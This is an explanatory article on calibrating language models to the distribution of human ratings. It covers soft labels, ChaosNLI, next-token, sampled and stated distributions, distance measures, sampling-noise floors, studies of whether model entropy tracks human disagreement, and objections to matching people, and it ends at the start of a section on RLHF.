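# Matching language models' confidence and judgements to the distribution of human ratings

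## Human ratings as distributions, and how to read one from a language model

People rate text at almost every stage of a language model's development. They score a chatbot's replies, choose the better of two answers, or mark comments as toxic. People who rate the same text often disagree, and researchers have usually reduced their answers to one label before training or testing a model. Many researchers now keep the disagreement. They treat the answers to each item as a human rating distribution, which is the share of people in a given population who would choose each answer, and try to make a model's judgements and confidence match this distribution.

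### Ten ratings of one reply

Suppose ten people rate a chatbot's reply from 1 (useless) to 5 (excellent), and their ratings are 1, 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5. The shares for each rating, from 1 up to 5, are (0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.4, 0.3). Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, write this counting rule as

$$P_H(k \mid x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[y_j = k]$$

where x is the item, m is the number of raters, and the bracket is 1 if rater j chose answer k and 0 otherwise.

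A training set can store this item with a hard label, which is a single answer, or a soft label, which is the share of raters who chose each rating. The hard label here would be 4, the most common rating. Researchers usually call this the "majority label" even when, as here, fewer than half of the raters chose it. Many datasets keep only the mean, which here is 3.5.

The majority label leaves out six of the ten people. Three of them gave a 5 and would hardly object to a 4, but the other three gave a 1 or a 2. The mean uses every rating, but at 3.5 it suggests lukewarm approval, when nobody gave a 3. Reporting both numbers doesn't help much. Another reply, with ratings 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, has the same majority label and the same mean, though nobody gave it a 1 or a 5. A developer can't tell from either number whether a reply will put off a fifth of its readers.

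The ten ratings only estimate the population's distribution. If 40% of the population would give a 4, the share in a sample of ten is typically off by about 15 percentage points, and in a sample of a hundred by about 5. Most datasets have even fewer than ten ratings per item. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, put the usual number at three to five. They cite an earlier finding that a little over ten raters per item is enough to capture the distribution. But in their own simulations, they tried to tell a perfect model from a copy with 30% of its answers scrambled, using measures that compare whole distributions, and on two of their three datasets the cheapest designs that worked needed 40 to 100 raters per item.

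### Why people disagree

The two people who gave the reply a 1 may have interpreted a vague request differently from the other raters, so the reply didn't answer the question they had in mind. They may have understood the request as the others did but disliked long replies. Or they may have been rushing and read the scale backwards. Most taxonomies of disagreement include ambiguity, differing tastes and values, and carelessness.

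Ambiguity and taste seem to explain most disagreements about chatbot replies. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged the same pair of replies. Not counting cases where nobody felt strongly, annotators disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read a sample of the disputed pairs from each dataset. Reply length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, mistakes that some raters catch and others miss in 14% and 24%, and an underspecified prompt in about a fifth of each. In one underspecified prompt, a user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server. One reply described what such a server does and the other printed a command prompt, and both are fair readings of the request.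 *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) locates ambiguity in the rater's instructions, which can also be vague. If a 1-to-5 scale doesn't specify whether accuracy outweighs tone, some raters may put accuracy first and others tone.

People's values differ somewhat by demographic group. Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, analysed the judgements of 16,221 US respondents on comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. For identical comments, the predicted probability of asking for removal was 0.33 for women and 0.30 for men, and it reached 0.39 for Asian respondents. These small gaps had a larger combined effect in Chen and Lee's simulations, where moderation reduced the toxicity that women perceive by 22.5% when 10% of moderators were men, but by only 12% when 90% were. The target distribution for a model therefore depends on which population the raters come from.

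Carelessness is harder to isolate because a mistake and a minority opinion look the same in the data. To separate them, *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) had four annotators label 500 items and write a reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the labels and reasons, including their own, with the names removed. On 188 items, at least one label had lost the support of everyone who gave it. Errors were therefore common, but most of the variation remained after those labels were removed: the average number of different labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of this research, cites another study in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time.

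*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) coined the usual name, human label variation, for disagreement that isn't error, and argued that it carries information wherever more than one answer is plausible. Much of this variation is between people rather than within them. In the annotations behind *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), annotators could choose several labels for an item but chose just one in 83% of responses. A form that accepts only one answer can also add noise, because even a careful rater who finds 4 and 5 equally reasonable must pick one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) model this effect separately from lapses of attention in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*.

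The five shares reflect all of this, so a model that matched the ten ratings perfectly would reproduce the raters' mistakes as well as their opinions.

### ChaosNLI: a hundred labels per example

The dataset that appears most often in this literature is ChaosNLI, which Nie, Zhou and Bansal introduced in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020). In natural language inference, an annotator reads a context and a statement and decides whether the statement is definitely correct (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). ChaosNLI has 100 new labels for each of 1,514 examples from the SNLI corpus and 1,599 from the MNLI corpus.

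With that many labels, the new majority differed from the original one on 25% of the SNLI examples and 32% of the MNLI examples. Nie and colleagues had deliberately picked examples on which only three of the five original annotators agreed, so these percentages don't represent the full development sets. The changed labels make up 3.78% and 5.08% of those sets, which have about ten thousand examples each.

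In one example, the context describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators chose entailment, but 93 of the hundred new ones chose neutral, presumably because headphones can be silent. In another, about a person gliding with a parachute, 50 of the new annotators chose entailment and 50 chose neutral, so adding more raters would not produce a clear single label.

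Nie and colleagues tried to rule out careless work as the cause of the spread. Workers had to pass a test on easy examples, which 39.9% failed. About one in ten of the later examples was a hidden check with a known answer, and workers who scored below 75% on these checks lost access to the task. The researchers also collected a second set of 100 labels from new people on a sample of the examples. On a distance scale from 0 (identical) to 1, the two groups' label distributions were about 0.06 apart on SNLI and 0.07 on MNLI. The best language models of the time were 0.22 away from the human distribution on SNLI and 0.31 on MNLI. On MNLI, giving all three labels equal probability did slightly better than any of these models.

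### Reading a distribution from a model

Ratings from many people form a distribution. Researchers use three methods to get one from a single model. The table applies each method to the reply rated by ten people, with invented numbers for the model.

| Source of the ratings | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people | 20% | 10% | 0% | 40% | 30% |
| Next-token probabilities, temperature 1 | 1% | 1% | 9% | 65% | 24% |
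| Next-token probabilities, temperature 2 | 6% | 6% | 16% | 45% | 27% |
| Ten sampled answers, temperature 1 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| Percentages the model writes out | 10% | 10% | 15% | 40% | 25% |

Next-token probabilities come from the way a language model works. It produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. To read a rating, the researcher shows the model the reply and the scale, stops just before the answer, and keeps only the scores of the tokens "1" to "5". A formula called softmax turns these scores, z, into probabilities:

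$$P(k) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{i} e^{z_i/T}}$$

T is the temperature. Raising it flattens the distribution, and lowering it towards zero concentrates the probability on the top answer. The invented scores behind the table are 0, 0, 2, 4 and 3. Dividing them by 2 lowers rating 4's share from 65% to 45%, much closer to the 40% of people who chose it. But no temperature changes the order of the options, so rating 3, which nobody chose, still gets a larger share than rating 1, which two people chose.

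The method takes a single pass through the model. It requires access to the scores, which some commercial services withhold, and the scores also depend on how the prompt is laid out. Models tend to favour whichever option is listed first, so *Seeing the Big through the Small* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) put each language-inference question to the model with the three options in all six orders and averaged the results. It used a default temperature of 20, which flattens the distribution very strongly.

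Repeated sampling needs no access to scores. The researcher sends the same prompt many times at a temperature above zero and counts the answers, which gives a sampled distribution. If the model replies with a bare number, the counts converge on the next-token probabilities at that temperature, so sampling gives the same result more slowly. The results differ when the model reasons in writing before it answers, because each run may reason its way to a different rating and the counts average over all the runs. Sampling takes many calls and gives a coarse result, since ten samples can only give shares in steps of 10%. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) found that, through chance alone, thirty draws from the true human distribution missed it by an average of 0.115 in total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences).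 The paper's variant asks the model for thirty answers in one reply, which takes fewer calls, but each answer can then depend on those before it.

The remaining option is to ask the model to write out the distribution, with a prompt such as "What percentage of people would give this reply each rating?" This stated distribution takes one call and works with any chatbot. However, the percentages are generated text, so they need not match the model's next-token probabilities or its sampled answers.

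*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested all three readings on the same models, which had to predict how votes would split between two replies. With Google's Gemma 2 9B, the mean squared error was 0.116 for next-token probabilities, 0.125 for ten samples and 0.126 for a stated probability. When the model reasoned before stating its probability, the error fell to 0.107, which is still a typical miss of about a third on a scale from 0 to 1. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B did worse with all four methods, but its error was also lowest when it reasoned first. The votes came from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing randomly chosen personas, so the results allow a comparison between methods but are little evidence of how closely any of them matches real people.

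### The stages of training

The distribution a language model produces depends heavily on how developers trained it. A pretrained model, or base model, has learned only to predict the next token across a vast body of text. Post-training is all the training that comes after that.

It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. The model still learns by predicting text, but the text is now prompts paired with good replies, so it learns to answer a question rather than just continue it. This stage could use the ten ratings directly, as a soft label for the model to reproduce.

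Human comparisons more often enter training through a reward model, a separate network that scores replies. Developers fit it to score the replies people preferred above the ones they rejected. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model.

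In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program rather than a person computes the reward, for example by checking whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is one algorithm for updating the model, and it works with rewards from any source. The model writes several replies to the same prompt, and GRPO makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely.

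Any of these methods can work from one verdict per item, which is mostly what human preference datasets provide. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025), the major public preference datasets either have a single annotator per item or collapse several annotators' labels into one.

### Who wants a match

Evaluators increasingly use an LLM judge, a language model that rates or compares texts in place of people. They usually score a judge by how often it agrees with the majority label. On the ten-rater reply, a judge that puts all its probability on 4 would get a perfect score. Guerdan and colleagues tested this method on five commercial models that rated texts for toxicity. The judge it selected performed 34% worse than the one they chose by allowing for items with more than one reasonable rating.

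Content moderators must make yes-or-no decisions about comments that divide people. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, audited a cheap commercial model on 142,658 comments. Each comment's soft label was the share of raters who had flagged it. When the model gave a comment a 0.97 probability of being toxic, only 49% of raters on average had flagged it. The model's confidence was also practically unrelated to how much the raters disagreed. A closer match to the raters would not solve every problem for moderators, though, because the same confidence was still the better guide to which automatic decisions were risky enough to pass to a person.

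For survey researchers, the result is the distribution of answers. Some use models to pilot a questionnaire or to simulate how a demographic group would answer it, and Meister and colleagues point out that such questions have no single correct answer. A model that always returned the most popular opinion would be useless as a substitute for a sample, because it would omit every other opinion.

Finally, developers train models on other models' judgements, because AI feedback is far cheaper than human feedback. The trained model then learns the judge's errors. If the judge only picks the better reply, a pair of replies that splits people 50 to 50 produces the same training signal as a pair on which everyone agrees. Li and colleagues therefore train the judge to report the share of people who prefer each reply.

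## Calibration to correct answers and calibration to people

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 60% of the days for which she forecast a 60% chance of rain. Most research on language models' confidence uses this idea, with correct answers in place of rain. But when a question divides people, "60%" could equally mean that 60% of people would give that answer. A model can be well calibrated in one of these senses but not the other.

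### Two readings of one number

Correctness calibration is a property of a whole collection of items. Take every item on which the model gave its top answer a probability of p. The model is calibrated if that answer is correct on a share p of them:

$$\Pr\big(\hat{Y} = Y^{*} \mid \max_k f_k(X) = p\big) = p$$

Here f_k(X) is the probability that the model gives to answer k, Ŷ is its top answer and Y* is the correct one. Human calibration applies to each item separately. For every item x and every answer k, the model's probability should equal the share of the population that would choose k:

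$$f_k(x) = \Pr(Y = k \mid X = x)$$

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) proposed the second definition, calibration to people, for tasks without a single right answer. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), a general introduction, lists it alongside the older definitions. The two kinds of calibration are easy to confuse. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that researchers often explain calibration by saying that an event with a probability of 70% should occur 70% of the time. The "event" may be that a rater picks a certain label or that the model is right. If a model gives 50% to each of two answers, this may reflect an even split among people or the model's own uncertainty.

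### A perfect match that scores badly

The standard measure of correctness calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). A researcher sorts the items into bins by the model's confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

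Suppose that on each of a hundred items, 60% of people choose answer A and 40% choose B. A model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4 every time, which matches people perfectly. Computing ECE requires a correct answer for each item, usually the majority label, which here is always A. The model's top answer is therefore always correct, but its confidence is only 0.6, so its ECE is 0.4 and it counts as badly underconfident. To reduce its ECE to zero, the model would have to give A a probability of 1, which would raise the total variation distance between its distribution and people's from 0 to 0.4.

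The majority label causes this failure. If the researcher instead checked each prediction against one randomly chosen rater, A would be right about 60% of the time and the ECE would be close to zero. But a low ECE would still be weak evidence that the model matches people on single items. If half the items split people 90/10 in favour of A, the other half split them 50/50, and the model reports 0.7 for A on all of them, a random rater picks A 70% of the time. The ECE is again about zero, although the model is 0.2 away from the share of people who choose A on every item.

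Baan and colleagues demonstrated the problem on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, which has a hundred labels per example. They scored an "oracle" that outputs the share of annotators who chose each label. Its accuracy was 100%, but its ECE was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that they had fine-tuned on ordinary labels. They then raised RoBERTa's temperature, the standard remedy for overconfidence, to 2. ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average total variation distance from the annotators only fell from 0.26 to 0.22, with fewer very bad mismatches but also fewer near-perfect matches. Even this result favours temperature scaling, because the researchers chose the temperature on the test data itself.

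They suggested replacing ECE with three comparisons between the model and the annotators: the difference in entropy (a measure of spread), whether the model ranks the answers in the same order, and the total variation distance. Changing the temperature can't affect the ranking, so RoBERTa's ranking matched the annotators' on 62% of the items both before and after the change.

### Measuring the distance between two distributions

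Papers in this field use at least half a dozen distances, and they don't always agree about which of two models is closer to people. In what follows, q is the human distribution and p is the model's. Two of the measures compare the shares answer by answer:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k| \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Brier} = \sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

Total variation distance (TV) is the share of probability that would have to move between answers to make the two distributions equal. The Brier score sums the squared gaps between the two distributions' probabilities for each answer, so one large gap adds more than several small ones of the same total size. With two answers, some papers count only one of the squared gaps, which halves the score.

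Two more come from information theory:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_k q_k \log_2 \frac{q_k}{p_k} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m)$$

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how surprising people's answers would be to someone who believed the model. Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence compares each distribution with their average, m, so it is symmetric and lies between 0 and 1. Many papers report its square root, called the Jensen-Shannon distance. A divergence of 0.18 is a distance of 0.42, so it matters which one a paper reports.

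The last pair is for ordered scales. P_k and Q_k are cumulative shares, meaning the share of ratings at k or below:

$$W_1 = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} |P_k - Q_k| \qquad\qquad \mathrm{RPS} = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} (P_k - Q_k)^2$$

The 1-Wasserstein distance, W₁, is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving the whole distribution by one point on the scale counts as 1. It equals the sum of the absolute gaps between the two cumulative distributions. The ranked probability score (RPS) uses the squares of those gaps.

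The table applies all six to the ratings the ten people gave a chatbot's reply, where the shares for ratings 1 to 5 were 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.4 and 0.3. The first two columns use the invented model outputs from the previous section (the next-token probabilities at temperature 1, and the percentages the model wrote out). The other two use the human distribution with the 0.4 at rating 4 moved elsewhere.

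| Measure | Next-token probabilities | Stated percentages | 0.4 moved from 4 to 3 | 0.4 moved from 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Brier score | 0.118 | 0.035 | 0.320 | 0.320 |
| KL divergence (bits) | 1.01 | 0.28 | infinite | infinite |
| JS divergence (bits) | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 1-Wasserstein | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Ranked probability score | 0.154 | 0.025 | 0.160 | 0.480 |

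Mistaking a 4 for a 3 is a smaller error than mistaking it for a 1. TV and the Brier score give both errors the same score because they treat the ratings as unordered labels. JS divergence gives the larger error a better score because some people chose 1 and nobody chose 3. Only the two cumulative measures score the larger error as worse, with Wasserstein distances of 0.4 for the smaller error and 1.2 for the larger. A paper that reports only TV or JS for a 1-to-5 scale therefore omits important information about how far apart the ratings are. For labels such as entailment, neutral and contradiction, the order is less clearly meaningful, and TV is easier to interpret.

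KL divergence is infinite if the model gives zero probability to an answer that somebody chose. Researchers therefore replace zeros with tiny numbers, and the result depends heavily on the number they pick. Chen and colleagues compared several sources with the hundred-person distributions on 341 language-inference items. The labels of four expert annotators had a KL divergence of 3.60, ten times the 0.36 for giving all three labels equal probability. The experts were closer by TV, at 0.296 against 0.350. Four people will often all miss an answer that a few in a hundred would choose, and each such omission greatly increases the KL divergence.

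### Scoring against a handful of answers

The table treats the human distribution as known. Researchers usually have only a few answers per item, often just one, and the choice of measure then affects which forecasts score well. A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probabilities.

Take the 60/40 item again. A model reports r for answer A, and the researcher scores it against one randomly chosen rater. The expected Brier score is

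$$0.6 \cdot 2(1-r)^2 + 0.4 \cdot 2r^2$$

which is lowest at r = 0.6, where it equals 0.48. A model that reports 1 gets 0.80. The log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the rater's answer, is also best at 0.6. With TV, the expected score is 0.6(1 − r) + 0.4r, or 0.6 − 0.2r. This keeps falling as r rises, so a model does best by claiming that everyone would choose A.

Baan and colleagues describe TV as a proper scoring rule, which is true if the scorer knows the true shares but can be false with any small sample. If the true split is 70/30 and five people rate the item, a model gets the lowest expected TV by reporting 80/20. The Wasserstein distance has a similar flaw, because a model scored against single answers does best by putting all its probability on the median rating. Its squared relative, the ranked probability score, is proper. TV and Wasserstein distance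 are good for describing how far a model is from a well-measured distribution, but the Brier, log and ranked probability scores are safer for training or choosing models on sparse ratings.

### The noise floor

Even a perfect forecast can get a nonzero error when few people rate an item. Suppose 60% of a population would choose A, a model reports exactly that, and five people rate the item. About two thirds of the time, the share of raters who choose A will differ from 60%, and the model will appear to be wrong.

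The average size of this error follows from the variance of a sample share. Among n randomly chosen raters, the share who choose answer k has mean q_k and variance q_k(1 − q_k)/n. The Brier score adds up squared gaps, so for a perfect forecast its expected value is the sum of these variances:

$$\sum_k \frac{q_k(1-q_k)}{n} = \frac{1 - \sum_k q_k^2}{n}$$

For the 60/40 item with five raters, this is (1 − 0.36 − 0.16)/5 = 0.096. With a hundred raters, it falls to 0.0048. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) call this quantity the sampling-noise floor and measure a model's remaining error from that floor rather than from zero.

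An imperfect forecast's expected Brier score is its true squared distance from the population plus the same floor. A model that reports 50/50 on this item has a true squared distance of 0.02 and an expected score of 0.116, so more than four fifths of its measured error is noise. The floor is the same for every model on the same ratings, so the difference between two models' average scores is still a fair estimate of the difference between their true squared distances. Ratios of scores can mislead, because a model that halves another's measured error may have removed nearly all the error that any model could remove. TV also has a floor, about 0.17 for this item with five raters and 0.04 with a hundred, but it can't be subtracted because it doesn't simply add to the true distance.

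In real data the true shares are unknown, and using the observed shares instead gives a slightly low estimate of the floor, because small groups look more unanimous than the population they come from. For example, five raters all agree on a 60/40 item 9% of the time. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects this on average. For the ten-rater reply, the corrected floor is 0.7/9, or about 0.08. The stated percentages have a Brier score of 0.035, so they are closer to these ten ratings than a perfect forecast of the population would typically be. A single item with ten ratings is not enough to tell whether the model was excellent or lucky.

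When an item has many ratings, a researcher can also measure by experiment how much error sampling noise alone produces. Baan and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 votes on each ChaosNLI item, treated them as a forecast and scored it against all 100, then repeated this with a second draw. The two human forecasts had almost identical patterns of error, while RoBERTa's errors, with or without the higher temperature, were often much larger. Sampling noise therefore can't explain most of the difference between RoBERTa's forecasts and the annotators' votes.

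### Whether a model's uncertainty follows human disagreement

An easier test than matching the whole distribution is whether a model is at least less certain about the items that divide people. Most studies of this use Shannon entropy:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Entropy is 0 when one answer has all the probability and highest when all answers are equally likely. The entropy of the ten raters' answers is 1.85 bits and the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities is 1.34 bits, so the model is too certain. The researcher computes both entropies for every item and correlates them.

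Entropy doesn't depend on which answers have the probability. If the 40% of people at rating 4 moved to rating 3, the entropy would stay the same. A model's predictions can also correlate highly with human ratings and still be far from them. Suppose three items have majorities of 50%, 70% and 90%. A model that reports 75%, 88% and 99% puts them in the right order of difficulty but is off by 17 percentage points on average. A model that reports 70% each time is off by only 13 points but doesn't distinguish between the items. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) therefore uses both a correlation and a distance.

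A group led by Kyle Moore at Vanderbilt University has studied this in the most detail, across three papers. In *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2025), Moore, Watson and colleagues started with 38 opinion questions from Pew Research surveys. Each question had at least 5,000 respondents, so sampling noise in the entropy of the human answers was negligible. They tested eight measures of uncertainty on small Llama and Mistral models. Entropy over the ten most likely next tokens followed human entropy best, though less well in the larger models. A regression that combined several measures predicted human entropy on held-out questions with a correlation of about 0.5. The researchers counted any correlation above 0.3 as meaningful, which is lenient for 38 questions because chance alone produces a correlation that large more than 5% of the time.

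The second paper, *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Moore, Roberts and Watson, 2025), tested ten models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,998 poll questions from the Roper Center's archive. This time, several entropy measures correlated at 0.5 or higher with human entropy in every model. But the models' top answer matched the most popular human answer on only 27% to 43% of the questions, where guessing would give about 27%, and their ranking of the answers was close to random. The models' entropy therefore seemed to reflect how much people disagreed on a question, but not which answers people preferred.

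The number of options may account for part of that correlation. For both people and models, entropy can reach at most 1 bit with two options and 2.6 bits with six, and the paper's entropy formula doesn't correct for this. The third paper, *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026), corrects human entropy for the number of options, and its results are weaker. It covers 30 open models with up to 13 billion parameters. On 8,724 opinion questions in the style of the game show Family Feud, the correlations were consistent but very weak. On reading-comprehension questions, they appeared in some models but not others. They were clearest on 421 general-knowledge questions that older adults had answered. On most measures, instruction-tuned models tracked human uncertainty less closely than their base models.

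In the third paper, the researchers also tried to predict human entropy from the models' activations, the numbers a network computes on its way to an answer. They fitted a linear regression, called a probe, to each layer's activations and tested it on questions not used in the fitting. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, the best probe had a correlation of about 0.6 with human entropy, compared with 0.32 for the best output measure. The best probe also did better in the other models. The comparison favours the probe, because it was fitted to human data and could use any layer, while the output measures were not fitted to anything. The probe may also have learned to recognise hard topics. Still, the result suggests that a model's activations can contain more information about human disagreement than its output probabilities do, and that a modest amount of human data might be enough to extract it.

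Newer models don't do much better when judged by their outputs alone. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two smaller open models to label the emotion in 2,000 Reddit comments, 40 times each. The correlation between model and human entropy was 0.20 to 0.24 for all four. An old RoBERTa model, fine-tuned on the same dataset, reached 0.47. In *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), human agreement rose with the model's certainty for two of three models on one dataset, and less regularly on another. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) found a similar pattern with images, including correlations of 0.24 to 0.55 on two benchmarks and cases where several models all agreed on an image that had divided people.

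Few of these datasets have thousands of respondents per item. The Reddit comments had three to five raters each, so their human entropies are very noisy, and no model could come near a correlation of 1. Bisharat and colleagues, whose Instagram comments had five labels each, give this as one reason not to take their figure of 0.12 too literally. But noise can't explain why a fine-tuned model scores twice as high as the others on the same comments.

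Disagreement between models may be a better signal of human disagreement than one model's uncertainty. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compares 13 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, with its three authors, all doctoral students in political science. The models and students followed the same instructions to classify 100 texts from each of 14 published studies. The models disagreed with one another mostly on the texts that also divided the students. A panel of models is therefore useful for finding contested texts, though the result doesn't show that the panel's votes split in the same proportions as people's.

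### When the human distribution is the right target

None of this settles whether a model ought to match people in the first place. The case for an LLM judge that reports the human distribution needs four premises:

1. The judge stands in for a particular population of raters.
2. On the item in question, nothing beyond those people's answers makes one answer correct.
3. Whoever uses the judgement needs to know how people divide, and not only which answer is most popular.
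4. The ratings on record are a fair estimate of how that population would answer if it took care.

If all four hold, the shares are what the user wants to know, and a judge that reports anything else misinforms them.

The reasons for calibrating to people hold most clearly for matters of taste. Suppose 60% of users prefer a brief reply and 40% prefer a long one. Beyond these preferences, no fact determines which reply is better for users in general. A developer who sees a judge's score of 0.6 for the brief reply knows that it will disappoint two in five users. A score of 0.99 would reflect only confidence that most users prefer the brief reply.

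The second premise is harder to defend for moral dilemmas. Suppose 60% of people think that a doctor may lie to comfort a dying patient. Someone who believes that moral questions have correct answers will say that the 60% could be wrong, as majorities have been before, and even someone who doesn't will want to hear the reasons, which a percentage leaves out. The human distribution is still the right answer to "What do people think?", which is all a survey researcher needs, but it is a poor answer to "What should the doctor do?" because majority opinion is at best one piece of evidence. A judge can avoid confusing the two questions if its output makes clear which one it answers.

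The second premise fails for arithmetic. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and 70% of people say that the ball costs 10 cents. The correct answer is 5 cents, so a judge that marks answers should put nearly all its probability on 5 cents, however many people would disagree. But a teacher who wants to predict her pupils' mistakes needs a judge that puts 70% on 10 cents. No single distribution can serve both purposes, so even in arithmetic the target depends on what the judge is for.

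The general-knowledge questions in Moore and colleagues' 2026 study are of this kind. Many models in the study were calibrated to correct answers, and their uncertainty also followed human disagreement to some degree. This is possible because questions that are hard for people tend to be hard for small models too. It probably won't last as models improve, because a model that knew every answer would be certain even on questions where people disagree.

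Careless annotation breaks the fourth premise. Suppose 90% of a population would choose A on a two-option item, but a fifth of the raters click at random. The expected recorded share for A is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, and a model that matches this share will overstate the dissent. If researchers use hidden check questions to estimate how many raters click at random, they can solve the same equation for the true share: (0.82 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.9. Without such checks, collecting more ratings reduces sampling noise, but the recorded share still converges to 0.82 instead of 0.9.

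### Objections to matching people

One objection, which generalises from the arithmetic case, is that raters make mistakes and a model that copies them will copy the mistakes. Baan and colleagues' 2024 paper separates the cases using an existing distinction between two kinds of annotation. Prescriptive instructions ask every rater to apply one standard, so any disagreement counts as error and correctness calibration is appropriate. Descriptive instructions ask for the rater's own view, so disagreement is part of the answer. The distinction is less clear in practice. Bisharat and colleagues gave raters a prescriptive rubric for Instagram comments, with an example for each level of severity, yet all five raters agreed on only 4.1% of the comments. The researchers concluded that the remaining disagreement reflects how subjective severity is. Some of it could equally be error, and the labels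 alone aren't enough to tell which. Raters' written reasons help, as they did in Weber-Genzel and colleagues' study.

The spread in ratings may also come from the instructions rather than from people's views. Nakamura and colleagues found some support for this. When they clarified a vague set of coding rules, people agreed more with one another and with the models. The distribution that a model should match therefore depends on the question as well as the text, so a researcher who rewrites the question has to collect new ratings.

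Others object that the raters may not represent the people who matter. If a pool of crowd workers is younger or more American than a product's users, a model that matches the pool perfectly will be wrong about the users. This is a serious problem, but majority labels from the same pool have it too, and they also discard minority views a researcher could have reweighted. Reweighting requires a record of who the raters were, which most datasets lack. Even a representative total can mislead. If half the population splits 90/10 and the other half 30/70, the total is 60/40, which describes neither half. Baan and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their 2022 paper, and it is one reason some researchers train models to match subgroups separately.

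Researchers also disagree about how much to clean the data. Bisharat and colleagues kept raters whom a statistical method might mark as unreliable, arguing that discarding them would impose a view of whose judgement is valid. Nakamura and colleagues, however, found that crowd workers agreed with the doctoral students much less than the language models did, which suggests that much of the disagreement among crowd workers comes from inattention. A reasonable compromise is to exclude people who fail questions with an obvious answer, as Nie and colleagues did for ChaosNLI, and to keep those who merely disagree with the majority.

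The hardest objection to answer is that users also need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, and a probability that matches how people divide can't also serve as that warning. When Bisharat and colleagues set aside 30% of comments for human review, accuracy on the rest was 77.0% if they chose the comments on which the model was least confident, and 75.0% if they chose those that had divided the raters most. Accuracy here means agreement with the majority label, but the result fits Yadav's finding that a model's own confidence was the better guide to risky moderation decisions. Baan and colleagues' 2024 paper recommends using the model's probabilities to describe how people divide and a separate signal to indicate how far to trust that description. The signal could come from a separate model that predicts errors, or from the disagreement among several trained copies. A model used as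 a judge could then report that people probably split 60/40, along with a warning that it was trained on few similar items.

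## What RLHF learns from human comparisons, and why it favours the majority answer

Developers who use RLHF usually keep one person's vote per comparison. In theory, a reward model can still work out from these single votes what share of people prefer each reply. Information about disagreement between raters is lost mostly in the next step, when developers train the language model to score well on that reward.

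### From video clips to chatbots

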